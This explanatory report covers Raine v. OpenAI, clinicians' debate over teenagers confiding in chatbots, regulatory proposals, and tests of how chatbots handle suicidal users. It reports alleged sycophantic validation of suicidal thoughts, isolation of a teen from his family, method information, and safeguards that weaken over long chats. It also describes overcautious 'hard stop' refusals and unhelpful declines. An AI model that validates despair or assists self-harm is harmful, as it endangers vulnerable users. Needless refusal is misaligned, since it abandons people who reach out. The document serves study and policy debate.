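# Mental health professionals on Raine v. OpenAI and teenagers' use of chatbots

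## The Raine lawsuit and how clinicians read it

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months before he died on April 11, 2025. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, not as a health product. Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Bloomberg Government called it the first suit of its kind against the company (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), although a family had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends and fictional characters, in the fall of 2024.

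Mental health professionals had worried for some time about people using chatbots as stand-in therapists. The Raine complaint gave them something more specific to argue about, with long extracts from one teenager's conversations. Psychiatrists, psychologists and suicide-prevention groups have since debated what went wrong, what regulators should require, and how a chatbot ought to respond to a user in danger. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.)

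### What the family alleges and how OpenAI answered

Both sides accept that the conversations took place, and OpenAI filed the transcripts with the court, but they disagree about how to interpret them. In the parents' account, as Courthouse News summarized it in *'Suicide coach'* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024. By late fall he was writing about his anxiety and asking whether he had a mental illness, and the chatbot became his closest confidant. The parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts instead of directing him to professional help, and that it drew him away from his family. In one reply they quote, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the side of him that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend." Their gravest allegation is that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods.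 It sometimes pushed back and urged him to get help, but the parents say he easily got past those safeguards.

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT's replies mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). The flags are more telling than the 1,275 mentions, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. If the count of flags is right, the company's software repeatedly detected danger. The parents allege that OpenAI tracked their son's decline and never acted on it.

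The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They cite its lasting memory of personal details, its humanlike mannerisms and its tendency to mirror users' emotions, and they say OpenAI rushed its release to compete with Google. Their seven claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, also lists deceptive business practices.

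OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 filing. According to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, the company attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI said in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances." It had submitted the transcripts under seal, and in December it reported that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed.

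"Misuse" is a legal term here, and it fits poorly with how suicide specialists describe a crisis. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now, says in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that people with overwhelming suicidal urges are in an altered state, their attention fixed on escaping pain. Someone in that state is unlikely to heed a clause in the terms of use. Whether the clause limits OpenAI's liability is a separate question for the court.

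Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to a second report in Fortune (2025). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on February 3, grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases in one proceeding and froze them until a coordination trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases were wrongful-death claims and only two involved minors.

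The group of coordinated suits had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026), and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families answer that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect like any other. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published by KQED the same day, reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Raines' account therefore remains a set of allegations. Separately, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did so in October, accusing it of unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another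 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Sycophancy and the long conversation

Much of the clinical argument concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user, even when the user is wrong or in danger. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker and associate professor at the University of Denver who specializes in suicide, explains in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) that companies train chatbots to affirm and support people, who then enjoy the exchange and come back. Suicidal people often believe they are worthless or a burden to others, and those beliefs need challenging. Sympathy for their pain can help, but agreeing with the conclusion they have drawn from it can do harm.

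Freedenthal tested this by asking ChatGPT how it would answer a person who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden. The sample reply more or less agreed with the person. One hypothetical question is weak evidence, and so is ChatGPT's explanation of why such replies occur, which she also quotes, because ChatGPT generated it without inspecting its own workings. OpenAI provided better evidence in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued. The company listed sycophancy among the faults it was trying to correct and reported that GPT-5, then its new default model, gave flawed responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

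OpenAI's motive remains in dispute. The plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and the state attorneys general treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention."

The same post contains an admission more relevant to months of conversation like Adam's. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company did not explain the cause. A likely one is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the user's framing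 has more influence in a long exchange. OpenAI also conceded that its classifiers, the programs that score content for danger, sometimes gave scores that were too low. The Raines similarly allege that the company's moderation software gave an image Adam sent on his last day a self-harm risk score of 0%.

OpenAI's admission of this flaw is credible because the company made it on the day it was sued. But OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, and only the full transcripts could establish whether the safeguards in Adam's chats weakened in this way or failed for some other reason.

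OpenAI has since worked on the problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can draw on these notes in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm scenarios improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, the gain was 39%. OpenAI gave no starting rates for either test, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

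### Three clinical readings

Allen Frances, professor emeritus of psychiatry at Duke University, blames ChatGPT's design. Introducing the interview with Whiteside, he calls it "unconscionable" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without safety testing and made engagement nearly its only priority, when the danger of validating vulnerable people was predictable. He also thinks the company has little reason to fix the problem properly, because a safer chatbot would be less sycophantic, less attractive and less profitable. Frances offers no internal evidence about OpenAI's priorities, and his claim that there was no safety testing goes further than the Raines' claim that OpenAI rushed the model out despite clear safety issues. His argument about incentives is stronger because it depends only on the assumption that people like being agreed with.

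Frances concludes, in a line that Freedenthal quotes, that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients." A contraindication is a condition that makes a treatment too risky to give. Doctors use the term when deciding who gets a treatment, but no doctor decides whether a teenager uses ChatGPT. Frances's rule is clear enough as advice to clinicians and patients, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot that anyone can open at any time should do when a suicidal person writes to it anyway.

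Freedenthal starts from that person. She signed an open letter from suicide-prevention experts urging the companies to adopt evidence-based practice. She counted 11 suicides that news reports had linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025, and stresses that she means "linked to, not caused by." But she also collects accounts from people who say ChatGPT kept them alive. One woman told the *Boston Globe* that it had stopped her from killing herself several times. In one study, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. In another study, of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a chatbot, about two-thirds said it had improved their well-being and 2.9% said it had not.

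Freedenthal grants that these are anecdotes and small samples, and mentions that one viral story of a chatbot saving a life (in a supposed heart attack) was a hoax. She does not mention that surveys also exclude anyone who died. Still, the testimonies make a flat prohibition harder to defend. She would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided that its makers can train it not to encourage, assist or coach. Her disagreement with Frances depends on what suicidal people would do if they couldn't use the chatbot. If they would tell a friend or a doctor, Frances is right. But Freedenthal cites research in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, what they were considering, so without the chatbot many may tell no one.

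A third, more practical reading comes from Hyler, a professor emeritus of psychiatry at Columbia University Medical Center. His *The Trial of ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) compares Adam's case with two others and identifies concealment, reinforcement and access to lethal means as the dangers to watch for. Concealment is the most striking of these in Adam's case. Hyler says Adam had attentive parents and a therapist, and told the therapist that he was not having suicidal thoughts. Hyler also says bluntly that no chatbot is as dangerous as unsecured lethal means at home. He thinks such access mattered more than the dialogue in one of the other cases, the suicide of a 14-year-old who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot.

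Hyler wants psychiatrists to ask every patient about chatbots as routinely as they ask about alcohol, including whether the patient has told a chatbot things they have not told the doctor. Hyler recommends recording the answers and, if the patient agrees, reading transcripts with the patient. Hyler also expects courts to call on psychiatrists to explain that suicide has many contributing factors and to say whether a chatbot could have been one of them.

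### Is suicide too unpredictable to blame on a chatbot?

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues against blaming chatbots for suicides. Psychiatrists with decades of experience cannot reliably predict which patients will die by suicide. Igor Galynker, who directs a suicide-prevention laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, lost three patients in nearly 40 years, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves. About half of people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. Some crises develop within hours. On this view, anyone who says a chatbot caused a death is claiming knowledge that specialists admit they lack, and nobody has evidence that the person's despair would have lifted without the chatbot. The article concedes that a chatbot can make a crisis worse.

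Freedenthal cites a study finding that roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before. Almost 50,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, so that would be about 5,000 of them. People don't usually conclude from those deaths alone that the therapists did something wrong. If a chatbot had a very large number of suicidal users, some of them would also die by suicide, however well it behaved.

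But she argues that unpredictability does not excuse the companies for a reckless or negligent product, and that people can and should expect a chatbot never to give instructions, goad someone to act, glamorize suicide or confirm that a life is not worth living. After a patient's death, reviewers judge a therapist by what the therapist did, and a therapist who had encouraged the patient could not use the difficulty of foreseeing suicide as a defense. The same standard can apply to a transcript, because avoiding encouragement does not require predicting who will die.

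The objection also applies less well to the Raine allegations than to Galynker's patients, who kept their intentions to themselves. Adam concealed his thoughts from his therapist, but if the complaint is accurate, he disclosed them to ChatGPT more than 200 times. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so OpenAI could not have known what would happen even from that many disclosures, but they were ample reason for caution.

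The objection still holds on causation. Jay Edelson, one of the Raines' lawyers, has promised to show a jury that Adam "would be alive today" but for OpenAI's decisions. No clinician quoted here claims to know that. Hyler and Freedenthal both worked from press reports and court filings, and Hyler says only that AI is "one variable that cannot be ignored." OpenAI's assertion that Adam's misuse contributed to the harm is also a causal claim, and it is no easier to prove.

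### The limits of a single case

If the transcripts bear out the complaint, *Raine* shows that a widely used chatbot could detect a teenager's distress, sometimes respond correctly, and still validate and assist the teenager's suicidal plans. One well-documented case is enough to show that a product can fail in a particular way, and engineers and regulators can act on that without waiting for statistics.

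The case cannot show how often the failure happens. Lawyers chose the extracts, and the case came to court because someone died. Conversations that ended with a call to a relative leave no court record. Thirty-three suits are better evidence than one that the problem recurs, but plaintiffs brought all of them because something had gone badly wrong, so they cannot establish a rate either. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many suicidal people use chatbots and what happens to them afterward. OpenAI has published estimates of the first number, but Freedenthal wrote in December 2025 that nobody knew how many of these people chatbots harm, help or both.

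Nor can a transcript show what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT. He might have told his brother, or his therapist, or nobody.

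## What the American Psychological Association told regulators

The American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body for US psychologists, began pressing regulators about chatbots that falsely claimed to be therapists eight months before the Raines sued. By the end of 2025 it also wanted rules for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people use them for emotional support whether or not their makers intended it. Screenshots were almost enough evidence for the first complaint, but the wider requests depend partly on a prediction about adolescent development that researchers have barely begun to test.

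### From fake therapists to ChatGPT

Two lawsuits against Character.AI prompted the campaign. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked with a character claiming to be a licensed therapist. A second suit, filed in Texas in December, involved a 17-year-old boy with autism who, his parents said, grew hostile and violent toward them while he was confiding in a "psychologist" character.

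That month the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. He asked it to investigate chatbots that pass themselves off as human and as licensed professionals, Harrison Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. The legal basis for his request was narrow but solid. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, and a false claim to a license is deceptive whether or not anyone can show that it injured a particular child. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers in its chats, which say that users should treat everything as fiction. But when Harrison Dupré asked one of its popular "therapist" characters whether it was a real person, it said yes and claimed to have a Harvard degree.

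Evans repeated the warning to an FTC panel in February 2025, according to *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), a New York Times story dated February 25 that ran in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. In a fuller version in The Salt Lake Tribune, Evans said the chatbots used algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do," because they encouraged dangerous beliefs instead of challenging them. A human therapist who gave the same answers could lose a license or end up in court.

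The story also quotes S. Gabe Hatch, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur. He accepts that chatbots need human supervision to conduct therapy, but fears that overregulation will slow a technology that could ease the shortage of providers. Hatch had clinicians and ChatGPT comment on vignettes about fictional couples in therapy, and 830 people rated ChatGPT's comments higher overall. But the raters judged written comments about invented couples, and an agreeable comment can please a reader without helping a patient, so the experiment doesn't really address Evans's concerns.

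On June 3, 2025, the APA issued a health advisory on AI and adolescent well-being. It asked developers to protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). The APA also warned that adolescents may mistake a chatbot's "simulated empathy" for human understanding and trust it too much, in a passage quoted in Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025). On June 12, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America sent the FTC and officials in every state a complaint about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, according to the federation's announcement, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025).

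The APA had made its arguments about impersonation and about adolescents before the Raines sued on August 26. Two of its psychologists then testified in Congress. Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, addressed a House health subcommittee on September 3. Mitch Prinstein, its chief of psychology, addressed a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, at a hearing where Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia also testified (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Neither Wright (2025) nor Prinstein mentioned Adam Raine in written testimony. Both used a Character.AI "psychologist" as their example of a dangerous chatbot.

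Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, asked Congress to:

- ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, such as psychologists, doctors or lawyers;
- make developers tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to an AI, and disclose enough about training data for outsiders to audit it;
- require independent testing, before release, of any system that minors may use, to look for harm to their psychological and social development;
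- make protective settings the default for minors, including strict privacy and limits on features meant to prolong use;
- keep a qualified human involved in high-stakes uses such as mental health care;
- fund independent long-term research and give the researchers access to company data.

The APA's main change came in November 2025, when its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) named ChatGPT alongside Character.AI as a product with "little to no evidence-base, expert input, or post-market monitoring." The advisory asked policymakers to close the gap between what makers say such products are for and how people use them. A company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it claims its software treats depression, but not if it offers a general assistant, even if many depressed people confide in it. Wright made the same point to an FDA advisory committee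 on November 6. The slides, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), also call for stronger evidence before release, monitoring afterward and a public list of the products the FDA has cleared.

This was much closer to the problem in *Raine*. Adam confided in ChatGPT itself, not in a character that falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist, so a ban on fake therapists would probably not have helped him.

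### What the surveys measure

The APA's evidence on how many teenagers use chatbots comes largely from the nonprofit Common Sense Media. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. In the survey, 72% had tried one, and about half used one at least a few times a month.

In its November advisory, the APA cites a more worrying result, that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. But the reasons for use that Wright showed the FDA committee, also from Common Sense Media, were mostly milder. The most common were entertainment (30%), curiosity (28%) and advice (18%). Only 12% said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family, and 6% wanted to feel less lonely. Even 6% of American teenagers is a large number of people. Reasons can also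 change; Adam's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 directly about mental health. About 1 in 8 had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The 72% figure is much higher because it includes people who tried a companion once out of curiosity. The lower figure is a better starting point for estimating how many young people turn to chatbots in distress.

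Newer polls suggest that the habit is also common among adults. Healthcare Dive cites an early 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, in which 1 in 6 people had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. In an APA survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, as many as 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. A psychologist with a large caseload may need only one or two such patients to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show what share of patients use AI.

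All these surveys measure use rather than harm. When researchers ask about results, most users report positive ones. Wright's slides cite a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues in which 63.4% of people who used language models for psychological support said their mental health had improved, while 9% had received harmful responses. These self-reports are weak evidence of benefit, since a sycophantic reply can feel helpful and still do damage, but they are not evidence of widespread harm. There is even less evidence about children. Congressional staff conceded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's memo for its *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025) that little research existed on how many under-18s use chatbots or for how long.

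### The argument from adolescent development

Because surveys can't establish harm, the APA's case for special protection of minors relies on older research into adolescent development. Prinstein first points out that the brain regions that drive a craving for attention and approval mature quickly at puberty, but the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and weighs risks, doesn't fully mature until the mid-20s. Teenagers therefore want social reward intensely before they can control that desire. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees supplies that reward without effort.

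The rest of the argument is that teenagers need practice at dealing with other people. Those who get on well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the following decades, and they tend to do better at work and in their relationships. They learn the necessary skills partly by quarrelling with friends, which teaches compromise and empathy in a way that constant agreement cannot. Prinstein fears a cycle in which a teenager who struggles with people retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice, meets more rejection and retreats again.

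Much of this is well-supported psychology, but the research is about people and their peers, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. Prinstein says every hour with a chatbot is an hour a teenager is not developing social skills with other humans. That is true by definition, but it is a loss only if the teenager would otherwise have spent the hour with people. Some would have watched videos or lain awake alone with the same thoughts. A few might use the chatbot to rehearse a hard conversation and then have it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 7% gave practicing social skills as a reason for using AI companions.

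Direct evidence is scarce. Prinstein says studies of adolescents consistently link using AI for companionship with greater loneliness and worse mental health, but cites only one unpublished manuscript, whose title refers to young adults. The studies are also cross-sectional, meaning they measure people at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. Prinstein also says young people are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers, but cites two works whose titles mention social media use and early childhood learning, not AI.

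Prinstein acknowledges part of this weakness in a footnote to the testimony, which discloses that several of the papers are preprints or preliminary data under review. In written answers to senators a week later, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Prinstein said only long-term studies could turn "theory-based predictions" into hard evidence. Prinstein also proposed several studies, including one that could produce results fairly soon. Researchers would have adolescents work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, then measure how well they solved problems and managed their emotions.

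Prinstein still thinks Congress should act first. In his view, waiting would repeat the mistake made with social media, which reached a generation of children before anyone regulated it. The comparison is a reasonable warning about timing, since a study that follows 13-year-olds into adulthood would finish long after today's chatbots had disappeared. It is a poorer guide to the size of the harm, because the APA itself concluded in a 2023 advisory that social media is not inherently good or bad for young people and that the effects depend on the child and on what the child does online.

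How much evidence Congress needs also depends on what it is asked to do. Banning chatbots from claiming licenses they don't have and reminding users that they are talking to software would impose little burden, and would make sense even if the developmental prediction turned out to be wrong. Testing before release is harder to design, because a trial lasting a few weeks can detect dangerous replies but not a slow loss of social skills.

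Limiting a chatbot's human qualities could also cause harm. The APA acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, especially those in unsafe homes. It also wants developers to limit chatbots' memory so that users are less likely to imagine a continuing relationship. But OpenAI's safety summaries depend on memory, so regulators would need to distinguish between storing a user's secrets to make the chatbot seem like a friend and storing information about a crisis.

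Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, would put more responsibility on families. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Prinstein considers parental controls useful but far from sufficient, because most parents have never used the products and cannot switch off a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Adam's case supports Prinstein's view, because Adam hid his suicidal thoughts even from his therapist.

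### The doctors' letters and the government's response

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, made overlapping requests in letters to the leaders of three congressional caucuses, which are informal groups that cannot advance bills themselves. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026) dates the letters to April 22, 2026. Like the APA, the AMA wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI and wants to ban them from posing as licensed clinicians. It also wants stricter standards for tools that minors use.

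The AMA relies less on theories of development and more on how governments regulate medical products. In *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, it asks for continuing safety monitoring and adverse-event reports, similar to what drug makers must provide. It would also restrict advertising in mental health chatbots, a measure that was not on Prinstein's list. Healthcare Dive reported that any chatbot that diagnoses or treats a mental health condition would need FDA review as a medical device. Adverse-event reports would ease the shortage of evidence by recording failures that now surface mainly through lawsuits. The device rule would be harder to apply to ChatGPT because, as the AMA points out, a chatbot can move from casual talk to therapeutic guidance within one conversation.

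Federal agencies have mostly gathered information. On September 11, 2025, nine months after the APA's letter and 16 days after the Raines sued, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It had already acted on false professional claims in February 2025, when it penalized DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer." In the fall of 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But CBS News connected the subpoenas with public concern about the most advanced models, a much broader subject than chatbots posing as therapists. The FDA held its advisory meeting in November 2025, and the House committee's staff wrote that month that the agency had approved no chatbot to treat a mental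 health disorder.

Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support* reported that members of Congress from both parties raised the dangers to young people at Wright's hearing but offered no proposals. The later GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that produce sexual content, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Foushee and Blake Moore introduced the House version on April 30, 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) endorsed the Senate version the same day, before a Judiciary Committee session on it.

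Prinstein requested the disclosure rule. The ban goes further than Prinstein's testimony, which called for safer design and testing but did not ask Congress to keep minors out. It would cover ChatGPT only if the law defined companions broadly.

States have moved faster. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI for therapeutic decisions, and California required developers to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal ideation. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and fears conflicting rules. Miller (2025), in *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*, reported that Democrats on the House committee objected in November 2025 to a possible Republican attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress had no reason to stop the states from regulating AI's harms.

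## Whether a chatbot should refer a suicidal user to a crisis line or a person

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service. As enacted, the law also requires operators to publish their procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. Suicide specialists generally want chatbots to mention a crisis line. They disagree about what should happen next, especially if the user refuses to contact it, and about when a company should alert someone else.

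### What clinicians do in a crisis

Clinicians begin by asking directly about suicide. Many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which sorts suicidal ideation into five levels, from a wish to be dead to an intention to carry out a specific plan. They then weigh the answers alongside other signals, such as a recent loss or access to lethal means, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's New York offices. The strongest signal is past behavior, particularly earlier attempts and self-harm, and most chatbots have no information about it. Risk can also rise or fall during a conversation, so a judgment based on the first message may soon be out of date.

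The clinician and the patient can then write a safety plan together, listing the signs that a crisis is building, ways of coping, people who can help, and steps to keep dangerous means out of reach. A crisis-line number belongs in the plan, but the rest is for the hours before someone is ready to call, or for when they can't bring themselves to. That is why Saltz and Leibowicz write that "call 988" is not a safety plan. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died by suicide, and it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

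If the patient needs more care, a clinician may arrange a warm handoff, connecting the patient directly with the next helper. The primer cites a study in which adolescents with depression and anxiety were significantly more likely to engage with care after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. But the study did not measure whether fewer attempted suicide, and the mental health service was in the same clinic, whereas a chatbot has no colleague on site who can take over.

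The last resort is active rescue, in which a clinician or crisis line sends police or an ambulance to someone in imminent danger, with or without their consent. It can save a life, but it also frightens people, especially those from groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization. One woman who wrote to Speaking of Suicide said ChatGPT saved her life, partly because she could tell it she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

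### Should the chatbot keep talking?

The Jed Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, takes the most interventionist position in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. It wants chatbots to connect users directly to a crisis line or a trained person, by warm handoff, whenever warning signs appear. It would also keep companion chatbots away from everyone under 18, because it believes simulated intimacy makes them slower to seek help and displaces real relationships.

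Even so, the foundation objects to chatbots "abandoning" young people or "shutting them out." It wants chatbots to guide them through safety planning, offer one-tap contact with a parent, counselor or crisis line, and send a follow-up message one to three days later. The follow-up imitates "caring contacts," brief messages from care providers that have reduced suicide attempts in some studies. No one knows whether an automated message would have the same effect. The foundation also wants chatbots to reset or pause in risky conversations and late at night, but a lonely teenager may well experience that as being shut out.

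In her interview with Psychiatric Times, Whiteside says a chatbot should be less like a therapist and more like a bridge to other people, and should become more directive as the person's distress rises. If someone planned to attempt suicide that day, the chatbot would offer to connect them to 988 and give them calming steps to follow while on the line. Someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go would need a less urgent response. The proposal depends on the chatbot judging urgency correctly. It would also give crisis lines more work, so Whiteside wants AI companies to help pay for them.

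Her coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience made similar requests in an open letter to OpenAI and other chatbot companies. Freedenthal was one of the letter's 26 signatories. According to Whiteside, the coalition wants chatbots to say "I'm a machine" whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts and to direct the user to trusted people and crisis lines. It also asks companies to draw on safety planning and caring contacts, and to avoid "carceral responses," meaning coercive measures such as police visits and forced confinement. The coalition emphasizes human connection because most suicidal crises are brief, and getting someone through one can prevent a death.

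Other critics worry more about chatbots that give a hotline number and then refuse to continue the conversation. In a passage that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, McBain and colleagues call this a "hard stop" and a possible "missed opportunity," because language models will routinely have suicidal users. Freedenthal asks readers to imagine working up the nerve to tell someone they want to die and having that person refuse to discuss it. She thinks this feels like rejection and encourages secrecy. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* adds that people who already know about the hotlines may have turned to a chatbot because they wanted something else.

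Freedenthal proposes that AI companies employ permanent teams of social workers, psychologists and other clinicians, who could take over when a user intends to attempt suicide soon. This would be a real warm handoff, and she argues that OpenAI could easily afford the salaries. It would also make the company a crisis service, whose staff would have a clinician's duty of care and would have to decide when to send the police.

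Jed, Whiteside and Freedenthal all want chatbots to withhold information about suicide methods, and none wants to leave a suicidal person with only a phone number. They differ mainly on how much a chatbot should do to help the person itself. One compromise comes from gatekeeper training ("question, persuade, refer"), which teaches teachers, clergy and other laypeople to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them to it. The gatekeeper keeps talking with the person, but aims to bring in someone else to help.

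### How chatbots respond in tests

In 2025 many chatbots could not even make a correct referral. Scienceline reported that a study that August found none of 29 chatbots responded adequately, and that 18 of the 23 that suggested emergency care initially gave numbers for another country. The same month, *Psychiatric Services* published a study in which McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded for risk. The chatbots generally declined to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, AP (2025) reported.

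The chatbots were sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about the lethality of different suicide methods. Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When OpenAI and Meta announced new protections a week later, McBain called them "incremental steps" and asked for independent benchmarks and enforceable standards, according to DRG News (2025).

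*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure based on the Columbia suicide severity scale, and 99.7% of the first replies recommended outside help. The scripted user then refused the help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

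How persistently a chatbot repeats a referral is, on its own, a poor measure of how well it cares for the user. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Chatbots that dropped the referral early also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what gatekeeper training teaches. The most obvious omission was asking why the person didn't want to call. Only 2% of replies urging outside help asked about such obstacles, although the chatbot might be able to address a fear of the police or a bad experience with a helpline.

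These results also show a weakness in SB 243's referral rule, which requires what nearly every chatbot in the study already did. People often refuse referrals in real life too. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis-line information while searching online about suicide call the line, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

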